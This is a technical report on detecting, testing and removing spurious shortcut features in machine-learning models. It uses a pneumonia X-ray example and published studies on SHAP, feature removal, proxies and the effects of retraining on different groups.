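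An example with one feature shows why. Suppose two models use only image sharpness, which is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the image being explained has a sharpness of 5. Model A outputs 0.7 for any sharpness between 4 and 6, and 0.45 otherwise. Model B also outputs 0.45 outside that range, but inside it the output rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. Both models output 0.7 for this image and 0.5 on average, so sharpness has a SHAP value of 0.20 in both. Yet making the image slightly sharper would raise B's output but not A's. If B's output instead fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over that range, making the image sharper would lower the output, and the SHAP value would still be 0.20.

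SHAP did little better than guessing in the paper's experiments, but the theorem doesn't show that it fails on most trained models. The theorem doesn't cover two-valued features such as scanner type, or LIME, because LIME's scores need not add up to a fixed total. It is compatible with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result that a feature is irrelevant if its score is zero everywhere, because that result uses every combination of feature values rather than one case.

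A designer can state exactly what the model might be doing and then test that by running it. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse this approach, and their watermark example takes about 20,000 runs of the model. That is practical for most models, and the tests below often need fewer runs.

### Change only the suspect feature

To test reliance directly, the designer takes a case without the suspect feature, adds the feature, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious score based on this test. If c is the class that the feature accompanied in training, x is a case without the feature and x⁺ is the same case with it, then

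spurious score = P( prediction for x⁺ is c | prediction for x is not c )

Suppose the test split for the pneumonia model has 1,000 patients, 500 of whom were scanned on a fixed scanner. The model diagnoses pneumonia in none of these 500. When the designer changes the scanner entry for these patients to "portable", the model diagnoses it in all of them, so the spurious score is 100%. A rule that diagnosed pneumonia from opacity alone would score 0%.

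The score counts only changes of class, so the designer should also record the average change in output. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, adding the feature could raise the output from 0.1 to 0.45 without changing the diagnosis. Many models could also score between the cut-offs that Adebayo and colleagues used, 85% for faulty models and 10% for sound ones. At a score of 40%, the feature still determines a large share of the predictions.

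Editing an image can introduce unintended changes. A pasted tag covers part of the picture, and a network may react to any unfamiliar mark. The designer can compare the tag's effect with that of a control edit, such as a plain patch of the same size in the same place. Many image features, such as a patient's age, are too diffuse to edit this way.

Copies of a feature can also hide the model's reliance on it. In the earlier example with ten identical scanner columns, changing one column lowers the output only from 0.90 to 0.82, so the diagnosis stays the same. Changing all ten together lowers the output to 0.10. The designer should therefore change closely related columns as a group.

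This test shows reliance but not whether the feature is spurious. Changing a suppressor also changes predictions.

### Shuffle the feature

Shuffling a column among the test cases changes the feature for many patients at once while keeping its overall distribution. Permutation importance is

error with feature j shuffled − error with the original data

As shown earlier, it falls to zero where relying on the feature doesn't improve accuracy. Counting changed predictions instead of errors avoids this problem and requires no labels. If half of the patients had portable scans, shuffling the feature changes about half of the pneumonia model's diagnoses, even at a hospital that assigns scanners without regard to illness.

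Shuffling can also create impossible patients, such as one scanned on a machine that their hospital doesn't own. Shuffling only within each hospital avoids this combination. Related columns again need to move together, and the designer should repeat the shuffle several times because each one is random.

### Compare accuracy between groups

Group accuracy requires no edits. The designer divides the labelled test cases by label y and suspect feature s, and calculates for each group

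accuracy(y, s) = correct predictions in the group / cases in the group

If a model relies on a shortcut, it should do badly in groups where the usual association fails. The table compares the pneumonia model with the rule that uses only opacity:

| Group | Share of patients | Scanner model | Opacity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable scan | 45% | 100% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, fixed scan | 5% | 0% | 20% |
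| No pneumonia, portable scan | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| No pneumonia, fixed scan | 45% | 100% | 80% |
| All patients | 100% | 90% | 74% |

The scanner model fails completely in the two small groups, even though its overall accuracy is 90%. The opacity rule also has large gaps between groups, although it doesn't use the scanner column. Opacity matches the scanner in 80% of patients, and in these data it predicts pneumonia only because of that match. A gap between groups is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the feature that defines the groups.

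Small groups also make the results uncertain. With 1,000 test patients, each of the two rare groups has only 50. If a model were right for 35 of the 50 patients in one group, its 70% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### Break the association

The designer can also measure accuracy on data in which the suspect feature no longer predicts the label. These may come from another hospital or from a balanced sample of the existing test cases. Alternatively, the designer can keep all the cases and give each one the weight

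w(y, s) = P(y) · P(s) / P(y, s)

P(y, s) is the share of cases with label y and feature value s. In the pneumonia data, the two common groups each get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and the two rare groups each get 0.25/0.05, or 5. With these weights, the scanner model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%.

This test comes closest to measuring how the model will perform in use, but it doesn't identify why performance falls. The opacity rule also drops from 74% to 50%. Both models would perform poorly wherever the association was absent, and only changing the scanner entry shows which one uses it. Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few patients, since each patient in a rare group counts nine times as much as one in a common group. Testing on data from another hospital doesn't require weights, but patients, equipment and disease rates may differ there too.

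### Vary how strongly the model encodes the attribute

A network can detect a patient's age from an X-ray using cues that nobody knows how to edit. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such cases, called ShorT. It trains many versions of a model that contain different amounts of information about age, then checks whether the versions with more information treat age groups less equally.

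They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and added a second output that predicted the patient's age. By adjusting the strength and sign of the training signal from this second output, they could make the network keep more or less information about age. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings.

To measure how much age information a network contained, the researchers froze it, trained a simple predictor of age on its internal features, and recorded the predictor's average error. The error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age, while always guessing the mean age gave an error of 13.6 years. The settings should cover the range between these two errors.

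They measured unequal treatment with a quantity called separation:

separation = ( |β₁| + |β₀| ) / 2

Here β₁ is the slope of a logistic regression that predicts from age whether the model gives a positive diagnosis, using only patients who have the condition. β₀ is the same slope for patients without it. A separation of 0 means that error rates show no steady change with age in either group. ShorT then calculates the rank correlation between separation and the error in predicting age. A negative correlation suggests a shortcut, because the networks from which age can be predicted more accurately also have more unequal error rates.

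Brown and colleagues checked the method by changing the association between age and effusion in the training data:

| Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a small age difference | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased, with an age difference of 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced, with similar ages | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The correlation followed the planted bias, which is good evidence that the test works for this task. Detecting age information in a network isn't enough to show that the network relies on it. Among networks that contained about the same amount of age information, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

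The results for a skin-condition model were harder to interpret. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model contained a lot of information about age, and its performance on acne varied strongly with age. Yet the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the variation. That is reasonable, but the correlation was not much weaker than the −0.224 they counted as a shortcut for effusion, and a non-significant result does not rule out a small shortcut.

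ShorT needs recorded ages and over a hundred trained networks, and it doesn't measure how large the shortcut's effect is. It tests a way of training a model rather than one finished model. It also defines a shortcut more narrowly than this report does, as an effect of the attribute that makes performance less equal without considerably improving it. For a scanner column in a table, changing the entry is simpler and shows directly whether the model relies on it.

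### From evidence to the next step

No single test covers every case, but their results in combination usually point to what a designer should do next.

| Pattern of evidence | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME disagree, and their settings differ | The disagreement may have nothing to do with the model | Match the settings and run both again |
| High in SHAP, low in LIME, predictions change when the feature is flipped | The model relies on the feature | Ask whether its link to the label will hold in use; if not, remove it and retrain |
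| High in conditional SHAP, output never changes when the feature is flipped | The model uses another feature that carries the same information | Flip the related features |
| Low in both, predictions change only when related columns are flipped together | The model spreads its reliance over several copies | Treat the columns as one feature |
| Predictions change when the feature is flipped, accuracy holds when the association is broken | The feature may be a useful suppressor | Keep it for now, and test the model on data from the places where people will use it |
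| Flipping has no effect, accuracy falls when the association is broken | The model may use a proxy or a different shortcut | Flip other features associated with the suspect one |
| Accuracy differs between groups, flipping has no effect | A proxy, harder cases, poor labels or too few examples may be the cause | Break the association, then check the labels and the size of each group |
| The feature is recorded but nobody can edit it | Reliance is still unknown | Test on balanced data, or use ShorT if there is enough computing power |
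| Low in both, output doesn't change for any realistic combination tried | There is no sign of reliance | Move on to the next suspect, and repeat the test after any retraining |

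## How is a spurious feature removed and the model retrained?

A designer removes a spurious feature by deleting it and everything computed from it, training a new model, and comparing the old and new models on data where the spurious association doesn't hold. Deleting a feature from a table may take one line of code. It takes more work to choose the evaluation data and to decide whether to delete the feature, because some faulty features need correcting instead.

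### The procedure

1. Record the suspicion and the reason for it. The note should cover both the evidence that the model relies on the feature and the reason why the feature's link to the label won't hold in use. For the pneumonia model, it could say that switching the scanner type changes the output by 0.8, and that the next hospital doesn't reserve portable scanners for sicker patients. Without the second part, the designer has shown only that the feature is influential, which is no reason to delete it.

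2. Set aside evaluation data in which the association is absent. These can come from another site or period, or from a balanced sample of the existing cases. The designer also keeps an ordinary test split, and uses neither set to decide what to remove. If several rounds of removal are likely, it helps to divide the outside data in two, with one part for comparing rounds and the other for a single final test. Otherwise the designer will tend to pick a round that did well partly by luck.

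3. Delete the feature and everything computed from it. If the hospital's severity score includes a point for a bedside scan, that score has to go too, or the designer has to recompute it without the point. The deletion must happen before training. If the designer kept the old pneumonia model and simply set every scanner to "fixed", the output would be 0.1 for every patient and the model would never diagnose pneumonia.

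4. Refit the preprocessing, feature selection and training settings. If a program filled in missing opacity readings by guessing them from the scanner type, those readings still carry information about the scanner. An automatic selection step may also have dropped a useful measurement because the scanner made it redundant, so it needs to run again on all the remaining candidates.

5. Retrain with several random seeds, since two runs on the same data can produce models that rely on different features. Training the original version with the same seeds shows how much of any difference is due to chance.

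6. Explain the new models with the same cases, background data and settings as before. A feature whose score has risen sharply may be a proxy for the deleted one. The designer then repeats the direct tests of reliance on any new suspects.

7. Compare ordinary, outside and group accuracy for the old and new models. A successful repair often lowers ordinary accuracy, because the shortcut helped there, but raises outside accuracy and accuracy in the worst groups. Retrained on opacity alone, the pneumonia model would make the same diagnoses as the opacity rule in the previous section. It would do better than the scanner model in the worst groups, but would still be right for only 50% of patients on balanced data.

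8. Stop or repeat. The designer can stop when outside accuracy is high enough for the intended use and the tests reveal no new shortcut. If they do reveal one, the procedure starts again. The pneumonia model has no other feature to delete and is still no better than guessing on balanced data, so the designer needs better inputs or patients from more hospitals.

### When to correct the data instead

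Deleting a feature is the wrong repair when it is useful but badly recorded or computed. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted such an error in US census data used to train a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the real age with the average, 38, a common way of filling in missing values. The model's predicted chance of a high income then jumped at age 38.

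Deleting the age column would remove the jump, but also a useful predictor. Recovering the real ages would be better. If they are lost but the designer knows which ages were filled in, dropping those people and giving the remaining high earners slightly more weight would also work. Marking the filled-in ages as "missing" would make the problem worse, because only high earners would have the mark.

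A feature can also cover the wrong period. Suppose a pneumonia model uses the number of antibiotic doses each patient received. If the count covers the whole hospital stay, it includes doses that doctors gave because they had already diagnosed pneumonia. The designer can stop the count at the time of the X-ray, so that it includes only information the model will have when it is used.

Some features are legitimate at one site and spurious at another. Three hospitals in a group might use portable scanners mainly for seriously ill patients, while a fourth uses them for everyone. If doctors at the first three can learn something new from the scanner type, the designer could keep it in a model for those hospitals and train another without it for the fourth. A hospital that joins later should get the model without scanner type until its own data show that portable scanners are linked to serious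 illness there too.

All of these corrections change the training data, so the designer still has to retrain and compare the models as in steps 4 to 8.

### Removing words from a newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested removal on 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of posts from internet discussion groups. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell from a post's words whether it was about Christianity or atheism. LIME showed that one prediction depended on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting", which comes from the message header, appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

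To estimate how the classifier would do elsewhere, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each subject. They also trained a cleaned version of the classifier, after manually removing many of the words that would not generalise. These were the accuracies:

| Classifier | Newsgroup test split | Outside web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier scored higher on the ordinary test, but on the web pages it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The cleaned version did 11.7 percentage points better there. Each classifier's accuracy on the 1,638 web pages has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain that lead. The cleaned version was still 19.6 points less accurate on the web pages than on the newsgroups. It may still have contained shortcuts, but web pages also differ from posts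 in style and content.

The researchers then asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each.

This task had four versions, each with 100 workers. The explanations came from LIME or from a simpler method that removes influential words one at a time, and the documents were chosen at random or by submodular pick. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions, and did best with LIME and submodular pick. However, they knew they had to choose one of two classifiers, which is easier than noticing a fault in a single model. The experiment also had no group that chose without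 explanations.

The removal experiment began with only the original classifier. Each worker looked at ten documents, with ten words highlighted in each explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ten people did this separately in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, leaving out the words that person had marked. Five new people then did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250.

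Average accuracy on the web pages improved over the rounds, and improved more when SP-LIME chose the documents than when they were chosen at random. Each worker took about 3.6 minutes, so a path of three workers from the original classifier to a final one took just under 11 minutes. A path removed about 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random documents. The workers did not know the web pages existed, so they could not have tailored their choices to those pages.

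The workers also agreed closely about which words to remove. Of the 200 words, at least half of the workers selected 174, and all of them selected 68. Ribeiro and colleagues take this agreement, along with the shrinking differences in accuracy between paths, as a sign that people were converging on similar, correct models. People can share a mistake, so agreement alone wouldn't show that the models were correct, but the better results on the web pages support the claim.

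The experiment is good evidence that people without technical training can repair a model, but the conditions were favourable. Every feature was a readable word, and the workers knew enough about religion to recognise that "Posting" was irrelevant. The classifier also performed so poorly on outside data that it had a lot of room to improve. A reviewer of the pneumonia model would need to know how hospitals assign scanners, because portable scans sound like a reasonable sign of illness.

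In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) later used the same newsgroups and web pages to test a similar repair of a neural network. The network had 30 internal detectors, each responding to certain short phrases. For each detector, ten crowd workers saw a cloud of these phrases and said whether they suggested Christianity, atheism or neither. If the majority disagreed with how the network used a detector, the researchers switched it off. They then retrained only the network's final layer.

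They did this for three networks trained with different random seeds and switched off an average of 14 detectors in each. Many of the phrases the networks had linked to atheism contained people's names, such as Keith and Gregg. The average F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. The result therefore doesn't depend on one type of model or on deleting single words, though both experiments used the same data.

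### When reviewers remove the wrong features

Reviewers can also delete words that merely look irrelevant. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine-learning experience to improve a random forest, trained on 400 film reviews, that predicted whether a review was positive. Each participant went through 56 of the model's most informative words and decided whether to keep or delete each one. They could see the F1 score on 100 development reviews with and without the word, and the model was retrained after every deletion.

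Participants deleted 28 words on average. The F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development reviews, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 test reviews that were not used in deciding what to delete. The fall was not statistically significant, so the deletions probably made little difference. A designer who reported only the development score would have claimed a four-point improvement that did not appear on the test reviews.

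The film review results are consistent with the newsgroup results, because the film reviews had no known shortcut and the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so there was less to gain from deleting words. The experiment shows the risk of deleting features without a specific reason. When judging a word, participants gave about three times as much weight to how positive or negative it sounded as to the change in the model's score.

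Wu and colleagues also simulated 97,200 editing sessions with different datasets, algorithms and ways of choosing features, and found no overall benefit. Edits tended to help slightly with 500 examples and hurt slightly with 5,000, perhaps because a person's guesses are less useful when the model has more data.

Removing a spurious feature can make the original fault worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried their method on networks that detected abusive messages but too often classified messages about women as abusive. They switched off an average of 12 of the 30 detectors based on the crowd workers' answers, and gender bias increased. Many of the remaining detectors responded to phrases that were both abusive and about gender, such as "these girls are terrible", which the workers had understandably judged relevant.

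The researchers then asked one person to switch off every detector that responded to gendered words, even if it also recognised abuse. This removed 18 detectors on average and reduced three of the four measures of bias, while the fourth stayed about the same. The F1 score fell by 4% on messages from the original dataset and by 1% on messages from another. The crowd's votes did not indicate that the bias would increase, so a designer needs to compare groups after every round.

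### Does the order of the explanations matter?

A reviewer who sees several good explanations first might become too trusting and miss later faults. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box around the area that a fictitious model had supposedly used to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

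In the first experiment, the model's box was right for 24 of the 40 photographs. Some participants saw most of the errors in the first half, some saw most of them in the second half, and the rest saw them spread evenly. The researchers scored participants' corrections by how much of the correct area their final box covered, and the average was 0.75 or 0.76 in all three groups. The order of the errors had a small effect on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. The final boxes of people who had seen more errors early overlapped the model's wrong boxes by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups.

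In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. The number of errors in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with the model in the second. The order of the cases therefore seems to be a minor problem, and a designer can shuffle them to reduce it further.

Whether the model's box was right made a larger difference. In the first experiment, participants scored 0.80 when it was right and 0.69 when it was wrong. Some of this gap comes from the task itself, because confirming a correct box earns a perfect score, while moving a wrong one requires precise placement. But corrections matter most when the explanation is wrong. Reviewing a real model for shortcuts is also harder, because reviewers have to work out what the model ought to use, whereas these participants already knew that the box should surround a face.

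### Misreading SHAP plots

Reviewers may also misunderstand the scores they base their decisions on. Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine the census model, which had the age error and five other common problems. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, whose output is a sum of separate effects that can be plotted directly. The researchers asked about each problem area, but participants noticed an average of only 2.5 of the six problems. Only four noticed anything wrong with age. One saw the high score at age 38, could not explain it, and concluded that it made sense.

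The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half of whom saw SHAP plots. For each type of plot, fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant, and about half did not understand it at all. Some participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did.

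A reviewer who misreads a plot could delete a harmless feature. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) points out that SHAP plots can show long bars even when every feature contributes little, so someone who ignores the scale may think they all matter a lot. People may also draw conclusions about the whole model from an explanation of one case, according to research reviewed in *Explanation Navigator* (2026). They might then delete a feature because of a single odd prediction.

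Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, compared practitioners with and without explanation tools. They gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model, including which feature they would remove if they had to remove one. The 25 people with SHAP plots answered 42.4% correctly and took an average of 4.6 minutes. The 25 without explanation tools, who often wrote their own code to investigate, answered 59.2% correctly and took an average of 19.7 minutes.

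The plots may have encouraged people to settle for the first plausible answer. An interactive tool that included SHAP scores did no better, at 41.7%. These figures cover all five questions, so they don't show how often people would have removed the wrong feature. But they suggest that a designer should allow time to check the data directly, even when the answer seems obvious from a plot.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 interactions between people and AI systems and found that explanations based on Shapley values did not improve analysts' performance but consistently made them more confident. To catch mistakes before retraining, a designer can ask a second person to judge each proposed deletion from the data and the written reason for the deletion, without seeing the plot that prompted it.

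## What happens to the rest of the model when a feature is removed?

Deleting a feature changes how the retrained model uses the remaining ones. The new model may recover the deleted feature's information from a proxy, rely more heavily on another shortcut, or make different predictions for cases that its training data doesn't cover. Accuracy can improve for some groups of cases and worsen for others, so overall test accuracy is a poor guide to whether the repair worked.

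### A proxy can keep the shortcut alive

Suppose the pneumonia data also record image resolution, q, which is 1 for a low-resolution image. Portable scanners usually produce such images, and q agrees with the scanner type, p, in 95% of patients, whatever their lungs look like and whether or not they have pneumonia. The designer deletes p and retrains. Of the patients with low-resolution images, 95% had portable scans, so the share with pneumonia is

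0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

Among patients with high-resolution images, the probability of disease is 0.14. A model retrained on resolution (q) therefore outputs 0.86 or 0.14, close to the old model's 0.90 or 0.10, so removing the feature barely weakens the shortcut. The aggregate SHAP value of resolution rises from 0 in the old model to 0.36 in the new one. If the new model also uses opacity, it outputs 0.89 for a low-resolution image with an opacity and 0.76 for one without, so its diagnosis still depends only on the resolution.

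A result from Tanaka and colleagues can be used to calculate how much harm remains. Under their definition of a spurious feature, a model's mean squared error in deployment is the error it would have if its output were averaged over the spurious feature, plus the variation in output that the feature causes. At a hospital that assigns scanners without regard to illness and where half of the patients have pneumonia, the old model's error is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and the error of the model that uses only resolution is 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38. Deleting the scanner type removed only about a fifth of the error that the shortcut added.

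Real X-rays contain many such proxies. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) found that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the imaging equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts in detecting COVID-19. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. They divided 100 of these images into 49 regions each. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. Covering the metal token in the corner would therefore leave a network with many other ways to tell the hospitals apart.

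### Predicting the deleted feature from the others

To look for proxies, the designer trains a second model to predict the deleted feature from the remaining ones and tests it on new cases. Perlich and colleagues did this with the patient number in the breast cancer data. In the pneumonia data, opacity and resolution together predict the scanner type correctly for 95% of patients, compared with 80% for opacity alone. SHAP scores for the second model can indicate which features carry information about the deleted one.

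*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) uses the same check for legally protected attributes and scores it by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two values of the attribute. Averaging matters when one value is rare. If only 1% of patients had portable scans, a model that always predicted "fixed" would be right 99% of the time, but its balanced error rate would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

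The second model should be at least as flexible as the one the designer plans to release. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested LEACE, a method that changes embeddings so that a linear model can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. The embeddings came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. On the data used for the erasure, a linear model did no better than chance, as the method guarantees. But a small neural network could still recover the attribute on new photographs, which a designer who checked only with a linear model would have missed.

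A proxy may still be worth keeping. Without opacity, for instance, the pneumonia model would have no medical information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adjusts proxies rather than removing them, changing their values until a test no longer identifies them as proxies. In its experiments, keeping the more predictive proxies unadjusted raised a model's test AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 compared with removing them. Adjusted proxies kept between 68% and 90% of that gain.

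### Why removing a redundant feature can increase the error

Accuracy can fall even when the deleted feature contains no information that the others lack. Khani and Liang (2020) explain why in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, using a linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many formulas then fit the training data perfectly. They select the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as common training algorithms tend to do in this situation.

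In the smallest example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. This training example gives no information about the effect of z₂.

- Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂.
- With s, the learner can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. The squared weights then add up to 2 instead of 4, so it prefers this formula.

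The second formula predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. By using s, the learner has in effect given z₂ a weight of α, although it has never seen z₂ vary. The true weight is 2, so whether this helps depends on α. For a test case with z₂ = 1, the errors are:

| α | Error with s | Error without s | Effect of removing s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Hurts |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | Helps |

In general, removing s increases the error when α is between 0 and 4. Using s helps only while s keeps the same relation to z₁ and z₂. Khani and Liang prove that if s can take other values, the worst-case error is always larger for the model that uses it.

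Removing s can affect groups differently. Suppose there is a third feature, all three true weights are 2, and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. After the same kind of training example, the model with s implicitly gives z₂ a weight of 2, which is right, and z₃ a weight of −2, which is worse than 0. Removing s therefore hurts people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps those who differ mainly in z₃.

Khani and Liang also prove that the relation between a spurious feature and the label isn't enough to predict the effect of removing the feature. Even if the two are unrelated in both the training and test data, removal can increase or reduce the error, depending on the other features. Balancing the data therefore doesn't guarantee that removal will be harmless.

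### Which groups gain and lose

Khani and Liang found the same uneven effects in neural networks. One network used CelebA to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. It received each photograph along with a separate yes/no entry for earrings. They trained it on 1,000 labelled examples with and without the earrings entry and repeated each experiment 50 times. These were the average accuracies (the last column is explained below):

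| Group | Share of people | With the entry | Without the entry | Without the entry, self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lipstick or earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Overall accuracy fell by one percentage point, while accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick rose by almost 26 points. Accuracy for people with both fell by 11 points, because the earrings had helped the model classify them correctly. If the four groups were equally common, average accuracy would have risen from 73.3% to 77.6%. Whether retraining raises or lowers overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of people in the test data.

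Even after the deletion, the network did much worse on people with only earrings than on people with neither. The earrings were still visible in the photographs, so the network may still have used them.

The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia. They treated 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", as spurious and replaced them with a neutral marker. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest difference in accuracy between identity terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 among harmless ones. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments but fell by 40 points on toxic ones.

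Part of that loss may not matter, because some of the labels were biased. For example, annotators had marked the comment "username is gay" as toxic, so a model could gain accuracy by copying their mistake. But the identity terms also carried some useful information, since the same comment can be toxic about one group but not another.

### Recovering accuracy with unlabelled data

Khani and Liang's remedy is a form of self-training. The designer first trains a model with the spurious feature and uses that model to label many unlabelled cases. The designer then trains a new model without the spurious feature on both the original and the generated labels. In the regression example, the new model can learn from the unlabelled cases how s depends on z₂, and so give z₂ a weight of α directly.

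In the lipstick experiment, self-training with 50,000 unlabelled photographs recovered most of the lost overall accuracy and kept most of the gain for people with only earrings. It helped less with toxic comments, where accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Self-training copies the old model's predictions whether they are good or bad. When α is −1, it would restore the wrong weight for z₂. The old pneumonia model would label every new patient by scanner type, so a new model trained on those labels would learn to use resolution or any other proxy for it. Self-training therefore makes sense only if the designer has evidence that the old model's predictions are good for the unlabelled cases.

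### Why removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another

When two features carry the same information, a model trained with a penalty on large weights splits the weight between them. If the designer deletes one and retrains the model, the weight on the other grows to compensate.

Khani and Liang show this with three core features, all with a true weight of 2, and two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. In the single training example, z₁ is 1 and the other core features are 0, so s₁ and s₂ are both 1 and the target is 2. The learner gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each. Without s₂, it gives z₁ and s₁ a weight of 1 each.

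Deleting s₂ makes the model more sensitive to changes in s₁. It also moves the model's implicit weight for z₂ from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2. However, the implicit weight for z₃ improves from −2 to 0, so the deletion helps some cases and hurts others.

In an experiment with photographs, a network received entries for both hair colour and earrings. Deleting the hair colour entry made the network rely slightly more on the earrings entry. Accuracy for people with only earrings, the group that the earrings entry misled, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. When the earrings entry took its least favourable value, accuracy dropped by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 15.4 before the deletion.

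Removing a useful feature by mistake can make a model rely more on a spurious one. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) proves that in linear regression, removing core features increases the weight of a spurious feature if that feature is positively correlated with the removed features' contribution to the prediction, after controlling for the remaining features.

### Larger effects in photographs with two shortcuts

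*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a set of photographs for studying models with more than one shortcut. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of pictures.

They corrected one shortcut at a time with a training method that gives more weight to groups with high error. The table shows accuracy before and after each correction:

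| Photographs | Correcting only the background | Correcting only the object |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training data | 97.8% → 96.0% | 97.6% → 95.7% |
| Unusual background only | 83.2% → 91.8% | 82.2% → 64.3% |
| Unusual object only | 86.5% → 69.1% | 86.6% → 95.2% |
| Both unusual | 29.3% → 39.5% | 28.8% → 40.8% |

Each correction helped with the shortcut it targeted but lowered accuracy by 17 or 18 points in the group where only the other shortcut was unusual. Accuracy on the usual mix fell by less than two points, because each of those groups makes up only 4.75% of it. A designer who tested only for the background shortcut would have concluded that the correction had clearly worked.

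Both shortcuts stayed in the pictures these models received, so the figures don't directly measure the effect of deleting a column. They are still good evidence that a designer should test for every known shortcut after each repair. When the researchers corrected both shortcuts together, accuracy on pictures with an unusual background and object reached 75.2%.

### Losing accidental support

Removing one shortcut can lower a model's accuracy on a group even if its reliance on the remaining shortcut hasn't changed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right answer, and the prediction is correct if the total is above zero.

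Suppose a model that identifies birds gives the bird itself a strength of 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. If the background misleads but the watermark helps, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the answer is right. Without the watermark, the total is −1 and the answer is wrong. The background's strength hasn't changed, but the bird's strength alone is too small to offset it. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support.

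| Photograph | Both shortcuts present | Watermark removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Both mislead | −3 | −1 | 1 |

In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers performance on the worst-performing group, though the model may start to fail on another group. The designer doesn't always have to remove every shortcut. Here, removing the background is enough because the bird then outweighs the watermark. This is a reason to remove the strongest shortcut first.

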